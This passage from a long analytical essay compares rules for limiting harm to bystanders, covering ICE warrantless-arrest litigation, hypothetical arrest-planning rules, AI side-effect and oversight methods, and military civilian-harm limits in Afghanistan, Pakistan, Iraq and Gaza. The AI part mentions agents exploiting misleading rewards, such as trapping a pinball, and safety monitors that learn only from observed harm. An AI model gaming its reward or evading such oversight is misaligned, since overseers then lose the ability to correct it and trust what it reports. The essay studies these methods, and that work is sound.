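ICE denied that the arrests were part of any policy or pattern and called the plaintiffs' arrests unfortunate individual cases, Courthouse News reports. Its lawyers also argued that a January 2026 memo had solved the problem by instructing agents to assess and record whether each person was likely to escape. Kasubhai doubted this because the memo did not match the evidence of what agents had been doing.

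In February 2026 Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the agent first finds probable cause that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that the government appealed in April, and Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that he certified the plaintiffs' class in June. ICE can still use ELITE under the order, but the order discourages choosing people because they are easy to locate. Someone with a reliable home address is easier to find again later, so agents usually have time to get a warrant. ICE could reply that a person who has noticed the agents may leave before they return, which is why the order requires a judgment about each individual.

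### Arrests by appointment

ICE can find people without a score when they have an appointment with the government, because the date and building are known in advance. In 2025, ICE began arresting people at immigration courts, often as they left a hearing, and at check-ins they had to attend while their cases were pending. The agency can arrest people this way only if they obey the order to appear, so it misses anyone who has stopped coming.

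ICE has defended courthouse arrests as safer because security staff have already screened visitors for weapons. That is a good argument about the arrest itself. A planned arrest in a guarded building probably endangers fewer people than a car chase or a raid on an apartment, so locatability and physical injury may be negatively correlated.

Arrests can also deter people from attending hearings and check-ins, a harm that a count of arrests leaves out. Someone who misses an immigration hearing can be ordered deported in their absence, so people who stay away for fear of arrest can lose cases they might have won. The government can also lose contact with people it could previously find. If, hypothetically, ICE arrested 50 people at check-ins and 150 others stopped coming, it would lose contact with three people for every one it arrested. This would be causal Goodhart, because the arrests would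 reduce the attendance that made people easy to find. Courts record who misses a hearing, so researchers could compare attendance at courts with many arrests and courts with few, though other changes in immigration policy would complicate the comparison.

### How far the comparison with strikes goes

In the tax studies, the harm falls on the people the software selects, so changing the objective changes who is harmed. In the home strikes in Gaza, the target could be the same man while the harm varied with who was near him. The tax studies are therefore strong evidence that ranking people by an easily predicted quantity can shift a burden onto those a better objective would have spared, but they are not evidence about how many bystanders a strike will kill.

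Immigration arrests are a closer match because they involve bystanders. Associated Press' *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026) describes a lawsuit challenging the arrest of immigrants whom agents "happen to come across" during larger operations. Agents who go where many targets live will come across more of the targets' neighbors.

The harms differ greatly in severity. A taxpayer can appeal an audit and get a refund late, but deportation can separate a family for years, and even a mistaken arrest takes away a person's freedom. M-J-M-A-, however, was free within four days, and about a month later ICE agents had to answer questions about her arrest under oath. People who survive an error can challenge it, so the public learns much more about how it happened than it does about most strikes.

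The remedy from the tax studies, ranking by expected unpaid tax, does not transfer directly to war either. It was worthwhile even though nearly a quarter of the audits found little or nothing, because an unnecessary audit takes time and causes worry. An army that ranked people by military value might strike a possible commander on weak evidence, because killing him would matter so much. To avoid this, it would have to keep a strict standard for identification and change only how it chooses the place and time of a strike.

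## Rules that limit harm, and what each one assumes

Suppose the police have firmly identified a wanted man and only need to decide where to arrest him. An arrest can injure people nearby if he runs, officers shoot or a crowd panics. For each possible setting, the planners estimate the chance of success, the number of bystanders who would be in danger, and the worst case, which is the largest number they consider plausible. All the figures are hypothetical.

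| Setting | Chance of success (*p*) | Estimated bystanders (*h*) | Worst case (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home at night | 0.95 | 5 | 10 |
| Market | 0.80 | 3 | 12 |
| Open road | 0.60 | 1 | 3 |
| Isolated work site | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

The same four settings give very different answers under different rules:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize success | max *p* | Home |
| Small penalty per bystander | max *p* − 0.05*h* | Home |
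| Medium penalty | max *p* − 0.15*h* | Road |
| Large penalty | max *p* − 0.25*h* | Work site |
| Cap on the estimate | max *p*, with *h* ≤ 3 | Market |
| Cap on the worst case | max *p*, with *w* ≤ 3 | Road |
| Two-sided threshold | *p* ≥ 0.9 and *w* ≤ 1 | Nothing qualifies |
| Ban on homes | max *p*, with homes excluded | Market |
| Ban on homes and markets | max *p*, with both excluded | Road |

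### Penalties and caps

The penalty, λ, is how much chance of success planners will give up to spare one bystander. At 0.05, they accept a loss of five percentage points per person, and the home scores highest at 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, followed by the market at 0.65. At 0.15, the road scores highest at 0.45, followed by the work site at 0.40, the market at 0.35 and the home at 0.20. The choice moves from the home to the market when λ passes 0.075, to the road at 0.10 and to the work site at 0.20. Planners who agree only that λ is between 0.10 and 0.20 will therefore still agree on the road.

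A valuable enough target can outweigh any fixed penalty. If *V* is the value of catching the man, the planners maximize *Vp* − λ*h*, and tripling *V* has the same effect as cutting λ from 0.15 to 0.05, so the home ranks first again. That ranking may be right if he is about to set off a bomb, but it is dangerous to let the people who want the operation decide what the target is worth. American planners raised a target's value this way when they relabeled a house with children on its roof as a weapons factory.

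A cap of 3 on the estimate rules out the home, however important the man is. But the cap gives planners no reason to go below it. They choose the market over the road because it raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, even though it also raises the expected number of bystanders by two and the worst case by nine. The market has the highest worst case of the four settings, but the rule permits it because its average is within the cap.

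Caps also depend heavily on the estimate. If someone lowers the figure for the home from 5 to 3, the home becomes permissible and is chosen. A penalty is vulnerable to the same change, since at λ = 0.15 the home would then score 0.50, higher than the road. But under a penalty each person removed from the estimate improves the score a little, while under a cap only the change that brings the estimate within the limit has any effect. Planners who are just over the limit therefore have a strong reason to rework the number, as the staff did before the strike on Hawija.

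Capping the worst case guards against unexpectedly large crowds, but someone has to decide what counts as plausible. A market could hold 40 people. If the worst case means the largest number physically possible, almost no option will pass, and if it means the number that planners expect to exceed one time in ten, the rule accepts a worse result in up to a tenth of cases. Combining a cap with a penalty works better than using either alone. With a cap of 3 on the worst case and a penalty of 0.25 on the estimate, the planners choose the work site. The cap applies however valuable the man is, and the penalty gives planners a reason to reduce the danger even when it is already below the cap.

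Both caps in the table apply to one arrest at a time. Two hundred arrests on open roads would each satisfy both caps but together endanger about 200 bystanders. Only a budget for the whole campaign, such as a limit on the sum of *h*, restrains the total, and it requires estimates that are right on average.

### Doing nothing as an option

The two-sided threshold requires both a high chance of success and little danger. The home is too dangerous, the work site offers too low a chance of success, and the other two fail both tests. America's near-certainty standard for drone strikes had the same form. A minimum chance of success makes sense alongside a limit on harm, because an operation that will probably fail endangers people for nothing.

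When no setting passes, the right answer is to wait. Software that must return one of the four settings cannot do that, so designers have to include inaction as a fifth option with its own value. Rules that use penalties need this option too. At λ = 0.25 the home scores −0.30, but a program that picks the highest score will still choose it if it is the only setting on the list.

The value of waiting is rarely zero, though. If the man will probably be on the road again next week, waiting might have a value of 0.50, which is higher than the value of acting on the road today at λ = 0.15. If he is likely to kill someone tonight, the value of waiting might be strongly negative. Planners who always set it at zero will act too readily in the first case and too slowly in the second. No penalty on the estimate can make them prefer a zero-value wait to acting at the work site, because the estimate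 there is zero even though one person might be present.

### Bans on classes of place

A place ban excludes some settings before anyone compares the rest. If *B* is the set of banned places, the rule is to maximize *p* over settings outside *B*. An officer only has to recognize that a building is a home, which is much easier than working out how many people are asleep in it. A ban is therefore the most robust of these rules wherever estimates tend to be too low.

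The main weakness of a ban is that it moves operations elsewhere. If the police ban only arrests at homes, the arrest moves to the market, where the estimate falls from 5 to 3 but the worst case rises from 10 to 12. If they ban markets as well, it moves to the road. Whoever writes a ban must therefore consider where operations will move next. A ban also rules out an arrest at an empty house while allowing one on a crowded road, and a wanted man who knows the rule can stay at home. The police can then wait outside or negotiate his surrender, but an army that cannot reach the house may be unable to do either.

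Designers of AI agents use similar bans. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guards for software agents, both of which run outside the model. Progent allows each action only the minimum access it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. In targeting, a ban on irreversible actions would stop every lethal strike. It would allow many arrests, since the police can release someone they detained by mistake, although they cannot undo an injury to a bystander.

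### Harm that nobody listed

All these rules count only people near the arrest. They omit the man's children waiting at the school gate, and neighbors who stop going to the market because they fear another raid. Planners could add a column for each of these harms, but they will not think of everything. An impact measure is meant to cover the rest by penalizing change in general.

In its ideal form, the machine leaves everything its objective omits exactly as it was, which is the case where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that gains in the proxy are real gains. With *s*ⱼ for the listed attributes and *s*ₖ for the omitted ones, their proxy is

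*Ũ*(*s*ⱼ) = *U*(*s*ⱼ, *s*ₖ at the start),

which is people's true utility with the omitted attributes frozen at their initial values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the hard part is getting a machine to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has identified. Their proxy also presupposes that designers know what the listed attributes are worth at the current level of the unlisted ones.

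Planners can refuse to act whenever a bystander is present, but they cannot keep everything else unchanged, because arresting or killing a man always changes the lives of people who depended on him.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a penalty that does not require a list of side effects to avoid. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the distance between the actual state and a baseline state. The results depend on the designers' choice of baseline and distance measure.

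Penalizing an agent for changing the world from its starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent other people's actions. In one simulated test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner, and the agent takes the sushi off the belt because eating it is irreversible. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt will then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent, and an intact vase counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. They also project both cases forward, so that an agent that puts a vase on the belt is penalized for the breakage that would follow several steps later.

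For the distance, they use relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(baseline → *s*) − *R*(current → *s*), 0).

Here *S* is the set of all states and *R* measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for greater damage. With the step-by-step baseline, it avoided all three faults in simulations on small grids with a few objects.

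Lethal strikes reveal a weakness that the vase example does not. In a simple world, states differ only in which of a dozen people are alive, and the agent can kill any of them. Once it kills *k* people, it can no longer reach any state in which at least one of them is alive, and those states are a share 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the total.

| People killed | Penalty, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|
| The target alone | 0.500 |
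| The target and one bystander | 0.750 |
| The target and five bystanders | 0.984 |
| The target and ten bystanders | 0.9995 |

The penalty rises with each death, but each adds half as much as the one before. Going from five dead bystanders to ten adds less than 0.02. The target's own death, which is the purpose of the strike, carries the largest penalty. Designers could weight the states differently, but they would then be deciding in advance which harms matter, and the method was meant to avoid that.

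The baseline is a problem in war too. If planners assume that another unit would have bombed a family's house anyway, the family's deaths are part of the baseline and add no penalty.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The agent has a set of *N* auxiliary goals, which can be random, and pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could achieve them:

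reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ/*N*) Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|.

*Q*ᵢ is the best result the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking the action, or after doing nothing. The rule assumes that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, including the true goal, which nobody wrote down.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested this in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves through a large grid of living cells. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. Green cells did not affect its reward, so the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. They used a single auxiliary goal, generated automatically from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

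| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty that includes no information about green cells. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks where little moved on its own, but its agent usually earned nothing when cells appeared at random. With the first penalty, the agent stopped moving entirely when the penalty's strength, λ, was too high. Turner and his coauthors also warn that their method restrains only what the agent has learned to do, so the agent can still make serious mistakes during training. An army could let a targeting system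 learn by random exploration only in a simulator, and the simulator would have to represent the people the planners had overlooked.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) explains why the penalty should work and, indirectly, why it fits targeting badly. The paper assumes that the designers will later tell the agent its true objective. It proves that, until then, the best policy balances expected reward now against the agent's ability to pursue a range of possible objectives afterwards. An agent that has kept this ability can recover lost reward once someone corrects it.

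But the agent preserves only its own options. After destroying a house, a targeting system can still watch, fly and fire almost exactly as before, so a penalty based on those abilities would be small. To make it larger, the auxiliary goals would have to depend on the residents, and somebody would have to list them. The formula also penalizes gains, so removing an enemy who had been limiting what the army could do might carry a larger penalty than killing his neighbors. The system also could not bring the neighbors back if its designers revealed a year later that they mattered.

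### Choosing at random from the better options

Quantilizers limit how hard a system optimizes instead of measuring what it changes. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, summarizes the proposal by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would probably take. It ranks them by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, so *q* = 0.1 means the best tenth. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

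The method's guarantee covers harms that nobody has named. Restricting the choice to the top *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm from action *a* and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (average harm under the base distribution) / *q*.

Suppose that careful officers would make 10 percent of such arrests at home, 10 percent at the market, 40 percent on the road and 40 percent at the work site. Quantilizing their choices by the chance of success gives:

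| *q* | Where the arrest happens | Chance of success | Expected bystanders | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As the officers would choose | 0.58 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Home 20%, market 20%, road 60% | 0.71 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | Home 50%, market 50% | 0.88 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | Home 100% | 0.95 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

At *q* = 0.5, the officers' caution still has a large effect, but at 0.1 the system does exactly what a maximizer would do. The guarantee also depends on a sound base distribution. If the officers already made 80 percent of their arrests at homes, every value of *q* up to 0.8 would send the system to the home each time. A quantilizer trained on the records of a unit that usually bombs houses would therefore reproduce that habit.

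The limit can be loose. In the earlier example of the selection effect, with four bystanders on average, picking at random from the most confident tenth gave an average of 6.6 bystanders, far below the guaranteed limit of 40. Always choosing the most confident of 1,000 occasions gave 8.9, so the improvement was modest.

Repeated use weakens the protection further. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When the harms add up, the limit still applies to each decision. But some harms come from a combination of actions, such as destroying both bridges to a hospital. If each decision can make its part ten times as likely, two independent decisions can make the combination a hundred times as likely.

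Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when a quantilizer offers the best guarantee. His model adds an unknown reward to the stated one and assumes that people's demonstrations do tolerably well on it. If the unknown reward has an upper limit, as it does when overlooked effects are mostly harms, quantilizing gives the best worst-case result. If the unknown reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

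Carey also trained agents on three games with misleading rewards. In a video pinball game, they could earn a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers beat the full optimizers in all three games. Compared with simply imitating human players, they did substantially better in one game, at *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from samples and only approximated the distribution in the theorem. This evidence favors quantilizing over maximizing a bad objective, but people's ordinary practice may be better still.

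*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning and reduces performance too much to be worthwhile. This objection is serious for a company selling AI agents, but weaker for the police, who would give up 24 percentage points of success at *q* = 0.5 and can usually try again. The report also discusses training agents to plan only a short way ahead. This can prevent schemes that take many steps, but it would not prevent the choice to strike a man at home, which takes only one.

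### Assuming the worst

A cautious planner could consider every objective that people might really have and choose the action with the best worst-case result. Without limits on those objectives, the planner would never act. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine might trade a tiny gain in a listed attribute for an enormous loss in an unlisted one, the best worst-case choice is to switch it off immediately.

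The method becomes useful when the set of objectives is limited. Suppose the police are unsure whether λ should be 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25. Every setting scores lowest at 0.25, so they choose the work site, which has the best score at that value. If they apply the penalties to the worst case and allow λ to be as high as 1, even the work site scores −0.60 and they make no arrest. The answer depends on which objectives they include, and anyone who wants the operation to go ahead can call the inconvenient ones implausible.

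*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses evidence to decide which of many theories of how the world works are plausible. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm, and the system updates the theories' probabilities as data come in. It then judges an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still credible, because the average prediction can be low even when a credible theory predicts that serious harm is likely.

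Suppose there are three theories about who is in a wanted man's house. Based on the data, the first theory, that his family has left, has a probability of 70 percent, and if it is true, an attack on the house would harm bystanders with probability 0.10. The second, that the family is still there, has a probability of 25 percent and puts the probability of harm at 0.90. The third, that other relatives have moved in as well, has a probability of 5 percent and puts it at 0.95. The weighted average is 0.34. A rule that forbids actions with a probability of harm above 0.50 would permit the attack if it used the average, but forbid it if it used the second theory.

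The system ranks theories by probability and treats a theory as credible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.2, the system keeps the second theory and rejects the attack, but with α = 0.3 it drops that theory and accepts the attack. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds at every step. The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. If nobody included a theory in which neighbors were sheltering in the basement, no amount of data will make the system account for that possibility.

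The method was tested on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that exploded if a payout was too high, ending a game of up to 25 rounds. With α near zero, the agent rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions and earned little. With α near one, it rejected few actions and often caused explosions. In between, it performed about as well as using the average, and sometimes caused more explosions while earning less. This is partly because the game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 90 percent guarantee would require α to be below about 0.0001. Most settings that let the agent play freely were too high for the guarantee to mean anything.

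The test also shows how risk accumulates when a limit applies to each action separately. Even a system that knew the true theory often exploded when it accepted a 10 percent risk per action. Over 25 actions at that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

Bengio and colleagues identify another problem, which is particularly serious in war. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions and no data can tell them apart. Once a record misses some harm, the data start to favor the theory about records. The researchers suggest that a system could treat interference with its records as a harm and so avoid the first instance. It is too late for armies to do this, because their records already omit many of the people they have killed.

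### Limits learned from past errors

Conformal risk control sets a threshold by checking how often each candidate would have failed on past cases. It needs no theory of the world. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* cases whose true outcomes are known and a setting λ that makes the system stricter as it rises. With a maximum loss of *B* per case, the method picks the least strict λ for which

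(total loss on the *n* cases + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

Suppose investigators have verified whether people were inside each of 99 houses. Software scores how likely each house is to be occupied and labels it empty if the score is below a threshold. Each occupied house labeled empty counts as a loss of 1. To keep the chance that the next house is occupied but labeled empty at or below 5 percent, the threshold may produce a total loss of at most 4 on the 99 houses, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. With fewer than 19 verified houses, even a total loss of 0 doesn't meet the limit, so the software may not label any house empty.

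The method was very accurate in tests that had nothing to do with war:

| Task | Past cases | Permitted error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in medical images | 1,000 | 10% | 9.87% |
| Labeling objects in photographs | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% |
| Answering questions | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% |

In each test, Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly split one dataset into past cases and new ones, so the two groups were alike. The theorem depends on this similarity because it assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have come next.

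Targeting breaks that assumption because an army does not strike houses at random. Suppose the 99 houses came from a neighborhood where half the households had left, and the software mislabels one occupied house in ten, for an overall error of 5 percent. The army then uses the threshold only for houses where its target seems to be home. If his family is there in 89 percent of those, as in the earlier example of household estimates, the error rises to about 9 percent. It rises further if families without working phones also get lower scores.

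Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction that gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It works if planners know how the mix of houses has changed and if houses that look the same are still equally likely to be occupied. For arbitrary changes, they prove only that the error is at most α plus *B* times the sum of the differences between each past case and the new one. With 99 houses, a difference of 0.01 for each raises the limit from 5 percent to 104 percent. A limit above 100 percent rules nothing out, though the true error may be far lower.

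Even when the assumption holds, the 5 percent is an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, specifies that this average is taken over both the past cases and the new one. If apartments were uncommon enough, a threshold could therefore satisfy the guarantee while mislabeling 20 percent of occupied apartments and no detached houses.

The method also assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss. The arrest example violates this assumption, because lowering the cap on the estimate from 5 to 3 moves the arrest from the home to the market and raises the worst case from 10 bystanders to 12. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the user chooses.

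*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares ways to restore the condition. One assigns each setting the highest loss found at that setting or any stricter one. In the arrest example, a cap of 5 would then count as a worst case of 12, because tightening it leads to the market. This is safe but can make the rule very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the guarantee needs stability, which roughly means that leaving out one past case barely affects the result. A rule that switches between a home and a market because of one revised estimate would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

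Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that new cases resemble old ones and adjust the rule as results arrive. Several overseers, which can be small AI models or simple checks, score each possible action and also a safe default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, a design borrowed from attainable utility preservation. The agent chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times this penalty, and then λ changes:

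new λ = old λ + η(loss − α),

where η sets the size of the steps and α is the permitted rate of harm. With α at 5 percent, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Adding up the changes over *T* actions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (η*T*).

The last term shrinks toward zero as long as λ cannot grow forever. A safe default action prevents endless growth, because a large enough λ makes the agent choose the default every time, so the losses stop and λ falls. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests whether agents behave unethically to win, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the reward. The violation rates closely matched the chosen targets. The method also worked in a coding test.

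This is the most attractive of the statistical methods for targeting, because wars change and it does not assume stable conditions. But it learns only from harm that somebody observes. If reviewers detect one harmful strike in ten, holding the recorded rate at 5 percent allows a true rate of 50 percent, and each undetected death makes the rule slightly more permissive. The feedback must also arrive quickly. The US military took more than three years to admit that a January 2017 strike in Mosul had killed 16 civilians, and until then its records would have led such a system to loosen its rule.

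## What happened when limits were tightened, loosened or bypassed

Armies have used several of these rules in war, but never as a controlled experiment. A commander who restricts air strikes usually changes other things in the same year, and the enemy and the battlefield change too, so if civilian deaths then fall, the rule is only one possible explanation.

### Bombing homes in Afghanistan

In May 2009 American aircraft killed dozens of civilians in the village of Granai in western Afghanistan. A US Central Command inquiry found that American forces had followed suspected fighters to buildings and bombed the buildings without being able to tell whether civilians were inside. In July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force, issued a directive that allowed air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds only under a few conditions. The published version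 omits those conditions. Troops could still call in aircraft to defend themselves if they had no other option.

The UN mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians killed in air attacks, and the US Air Force published the number of weapons that US and allied aircraft released.

| Year | Civilians killed in air attacks | Weapons released (approximate) | Deaths per 100 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 5,100 | 11 |
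| 2009 | 359 | 4,200 | 9 |
| 2010 | 171 | 5,100 | 3 |
| 2011 | 187 | 5,400 | 3 |

Aircraft released about as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008 but killed 69 percent fewer civilians, so an overall reduction in bombing cannot explain the decline in deaths. The decline seems to reflect a change in where the bombs fell, which was the directive's aim.

McChrystal's rules may not account for all of the improvement. His predecessor had already tightened the rules in 2008. The number of American troops roughly tripled between the end of 2008 and the middle of 2010, so more units could surround a house instead of bombing it. The weapons figures also leave out attack helicopters, while the UN's figures include their victims. The UN attributed 80 civilian deaths to night raids on homes in 2010, down from 98 the year before, so the harm does not appear to have moved from air strikes to those raids.

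Many soldiers complained that the directive put them in danger. Deaths among foreign troops rose from 521 in 2009 to 711 in 2010, according to the website iCasualties, but the force was also growing quickly and moving into insurgent-held areas. There is also evidence that sparing civilians protected soldiers. In a 2010 study, the political scientist Luke Condra and colleagues estimated that when foreign troops killed two civilians, about six extra attacks followed in that district over the next six weeks.

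The exception for self-defense remained a weak point. In June 2012, troops who had come under fire from a house in Logar province called in an air strike that killed 18 civilians. General John Allen, then in command, responded by limiting air strikes on homes to self-defense when troops had no other way out.

### Near certainty, from 2013 to 2026

In May 2013, President Obama signed rules for strikes outside active war zones. They required near certainty that the target was present and that no noncombatants would be hurt. The target also had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

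The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit, tracked the CIA's strikes in Pakistan before and after:

| Year | Strikes | Civilians reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 128 | 89–197 |
| 2011 | 75 | 52–152 |
| 2012 | 50 | 13–63 |
| 2013 | 27 | 0–4 |
| 2014 | 25 | 0–2 |
| 2015 | 13 | 2–5 |

Most of the fall in civilian deaths per strike came before the standard. By the lower figures, the CIA killed about 0.7 civilians per strike in 2011 and about 0.3 in 2012. In 2011, after the attack on the jirga at Datta Khel, the White House had given the State Department more say over strikes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2015 that the CIA also had a secret waiver from the imminent-threat requirement in Pakistan. The standard may have helped keep deaths low, but the figures cannot show that it reduced them.

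The standard also failed at least twice in ways that better enforcement might not have prevented. In December 2013 a US drone attacked a wedding convoy in Yemen and killed 12 men. Human Rights Watch concluded that some or all of them may have been civilians, while American officials maintained that they were militants. In January 2015 the CIA killed two hostages in a compound that officials had been nearly certain held no civilians. Such a standard limits what officials may do based on what they believe, so it gives no protection when those beliefs are wrong.

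President Trump replaced the rules in 2017. The New York Times reported in 2021 that his administration's plans for some countries had kept the near-certainty standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not hurt civilian men. This weakened protection for the bystanders whom analysts most often mistake for fighters. President Biden restored the near-certainty standard for all civilians in October 2022. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Trump had again loosened the limits and let commanders approve more strikes themselves.

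American strikes in Somalia then rose from about 10 in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. In Yemen, Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in 52 days of American bombing in the spring of 2025, nearly as many as the 258 it had recorded there over the previous 23 years. But the 2025 bombing was part of an open war against the Houthi movement, which controls much of Yemen, while the earlier campaign consisted of occasional drone strikes on al-Qaeda. Even if Obama's standard had still been in force, it might not have applied to such a war.

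The boat strikes that the US military was still carrying out in November 2026 show a different weakness. The administration calls everyone on the boats a narco-terrorist. Officials who accept that description could be nearly certain that a strike would kill no civilians without knowing who anyone on the boat was.

### American harm caps

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved. For those strikes, the threshold determined only who made the decision, though it may have kept commanders from proposing others that they expected Rumsfeld to refuse.

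A cap also does not address strikes on places where the target is not present. American forces in that war tried to kill Iraqi leaders by locating their satellite phones, which gave positions accurate only to within about 100 meters. A circle of that radius covers more than four soccer fields. Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that about 50 strikes on leaders had killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets.

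The United States raised its caps on expected civilian deaths during the war against the Islamic State. Before late 2015, commanders could approve strikes expected to kill civilians only in limited cases. After that, they could accept up to ten expected deaths in some areas, officials told USA Today. In December 2016, the military also let officers closer to the fighting approve strikes.

Airwars' minimum estimate of civilians killed by the American-led coalition rose from 1,243 in 2016 to 3,923 in 2017. The coalition released about 30,700 weapons in 2016 and 39,600 in 2017, so deaths per weapon more than doubled. However, in 2017 the coalition was fighting in west Mosul and Raqqa, where the Islamic State had trapped many civilians, so more people would probably have died even under the old rules. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare similar strikes in the same city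 before and after a rule change, but the caps for each area remain largely secret.

### Gaza's changing limits

Israel changed its limits faster and further. According to Kingsley's 2024 investigation for the New York Times, an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including strikes on junior fighters whom the military had not prioritized in earlier wars. Previously, officers could often strike only if they expected to hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more.

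The next day another order allowed strikes across Gaza to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officers would have reached this limit after 25 strikes that each endangered 20 civilians. Military officials told the Times it was a precaution to restrain the number of attacks. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US military academy at West Point, warned that officers might have seen it as a quota to fill. Two days later the military dropped the limit, which was the only known rule restricting the campaign's total expected harm.

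From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat to Israeli troops. By late January 2024 they needed it for nearly all deadly strikes, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders.

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described a different sequence. B., who had used Lavender, said that after about a week the limit fell from 15 to five, which made it hard to bomb a man at home with his family, and that it later rose again. The two accounts may describe different units or types of target, or B. may have misremembered the dates. In both accounts, the limit was much higher than in earlier wars and the military could change it within days.

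The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its methods complied with the law. It called the conflict "unprecedented" and cited the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Those conditions could justify accepting more risk to civilians for some targets, but they don't explain why the military suddenly accepted so many more civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter who had been hiding in the same city the week before.

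The daily death toll in Gaza fell after the limits were tightened, but this may be mainly because Israel was firing less. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first seven weeks of the war, or about 300 a day, and roughly 24,000 in the next eight months, or about 100 a day. The Times found that Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined. That is about five deaths for every ten munitions at first, and at least eight for every ten later. The ratio is crude because the deaths include fighters, people killed by ground troops and bodies recovered late, but there is no sign in it that the average strike became safer.

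B.'s account is better evidence that a cap can work, and it suggests why the effect didn't last. The officers could not exceed the limit on their own authority, but their superiors wanted more targets and could raise it.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan

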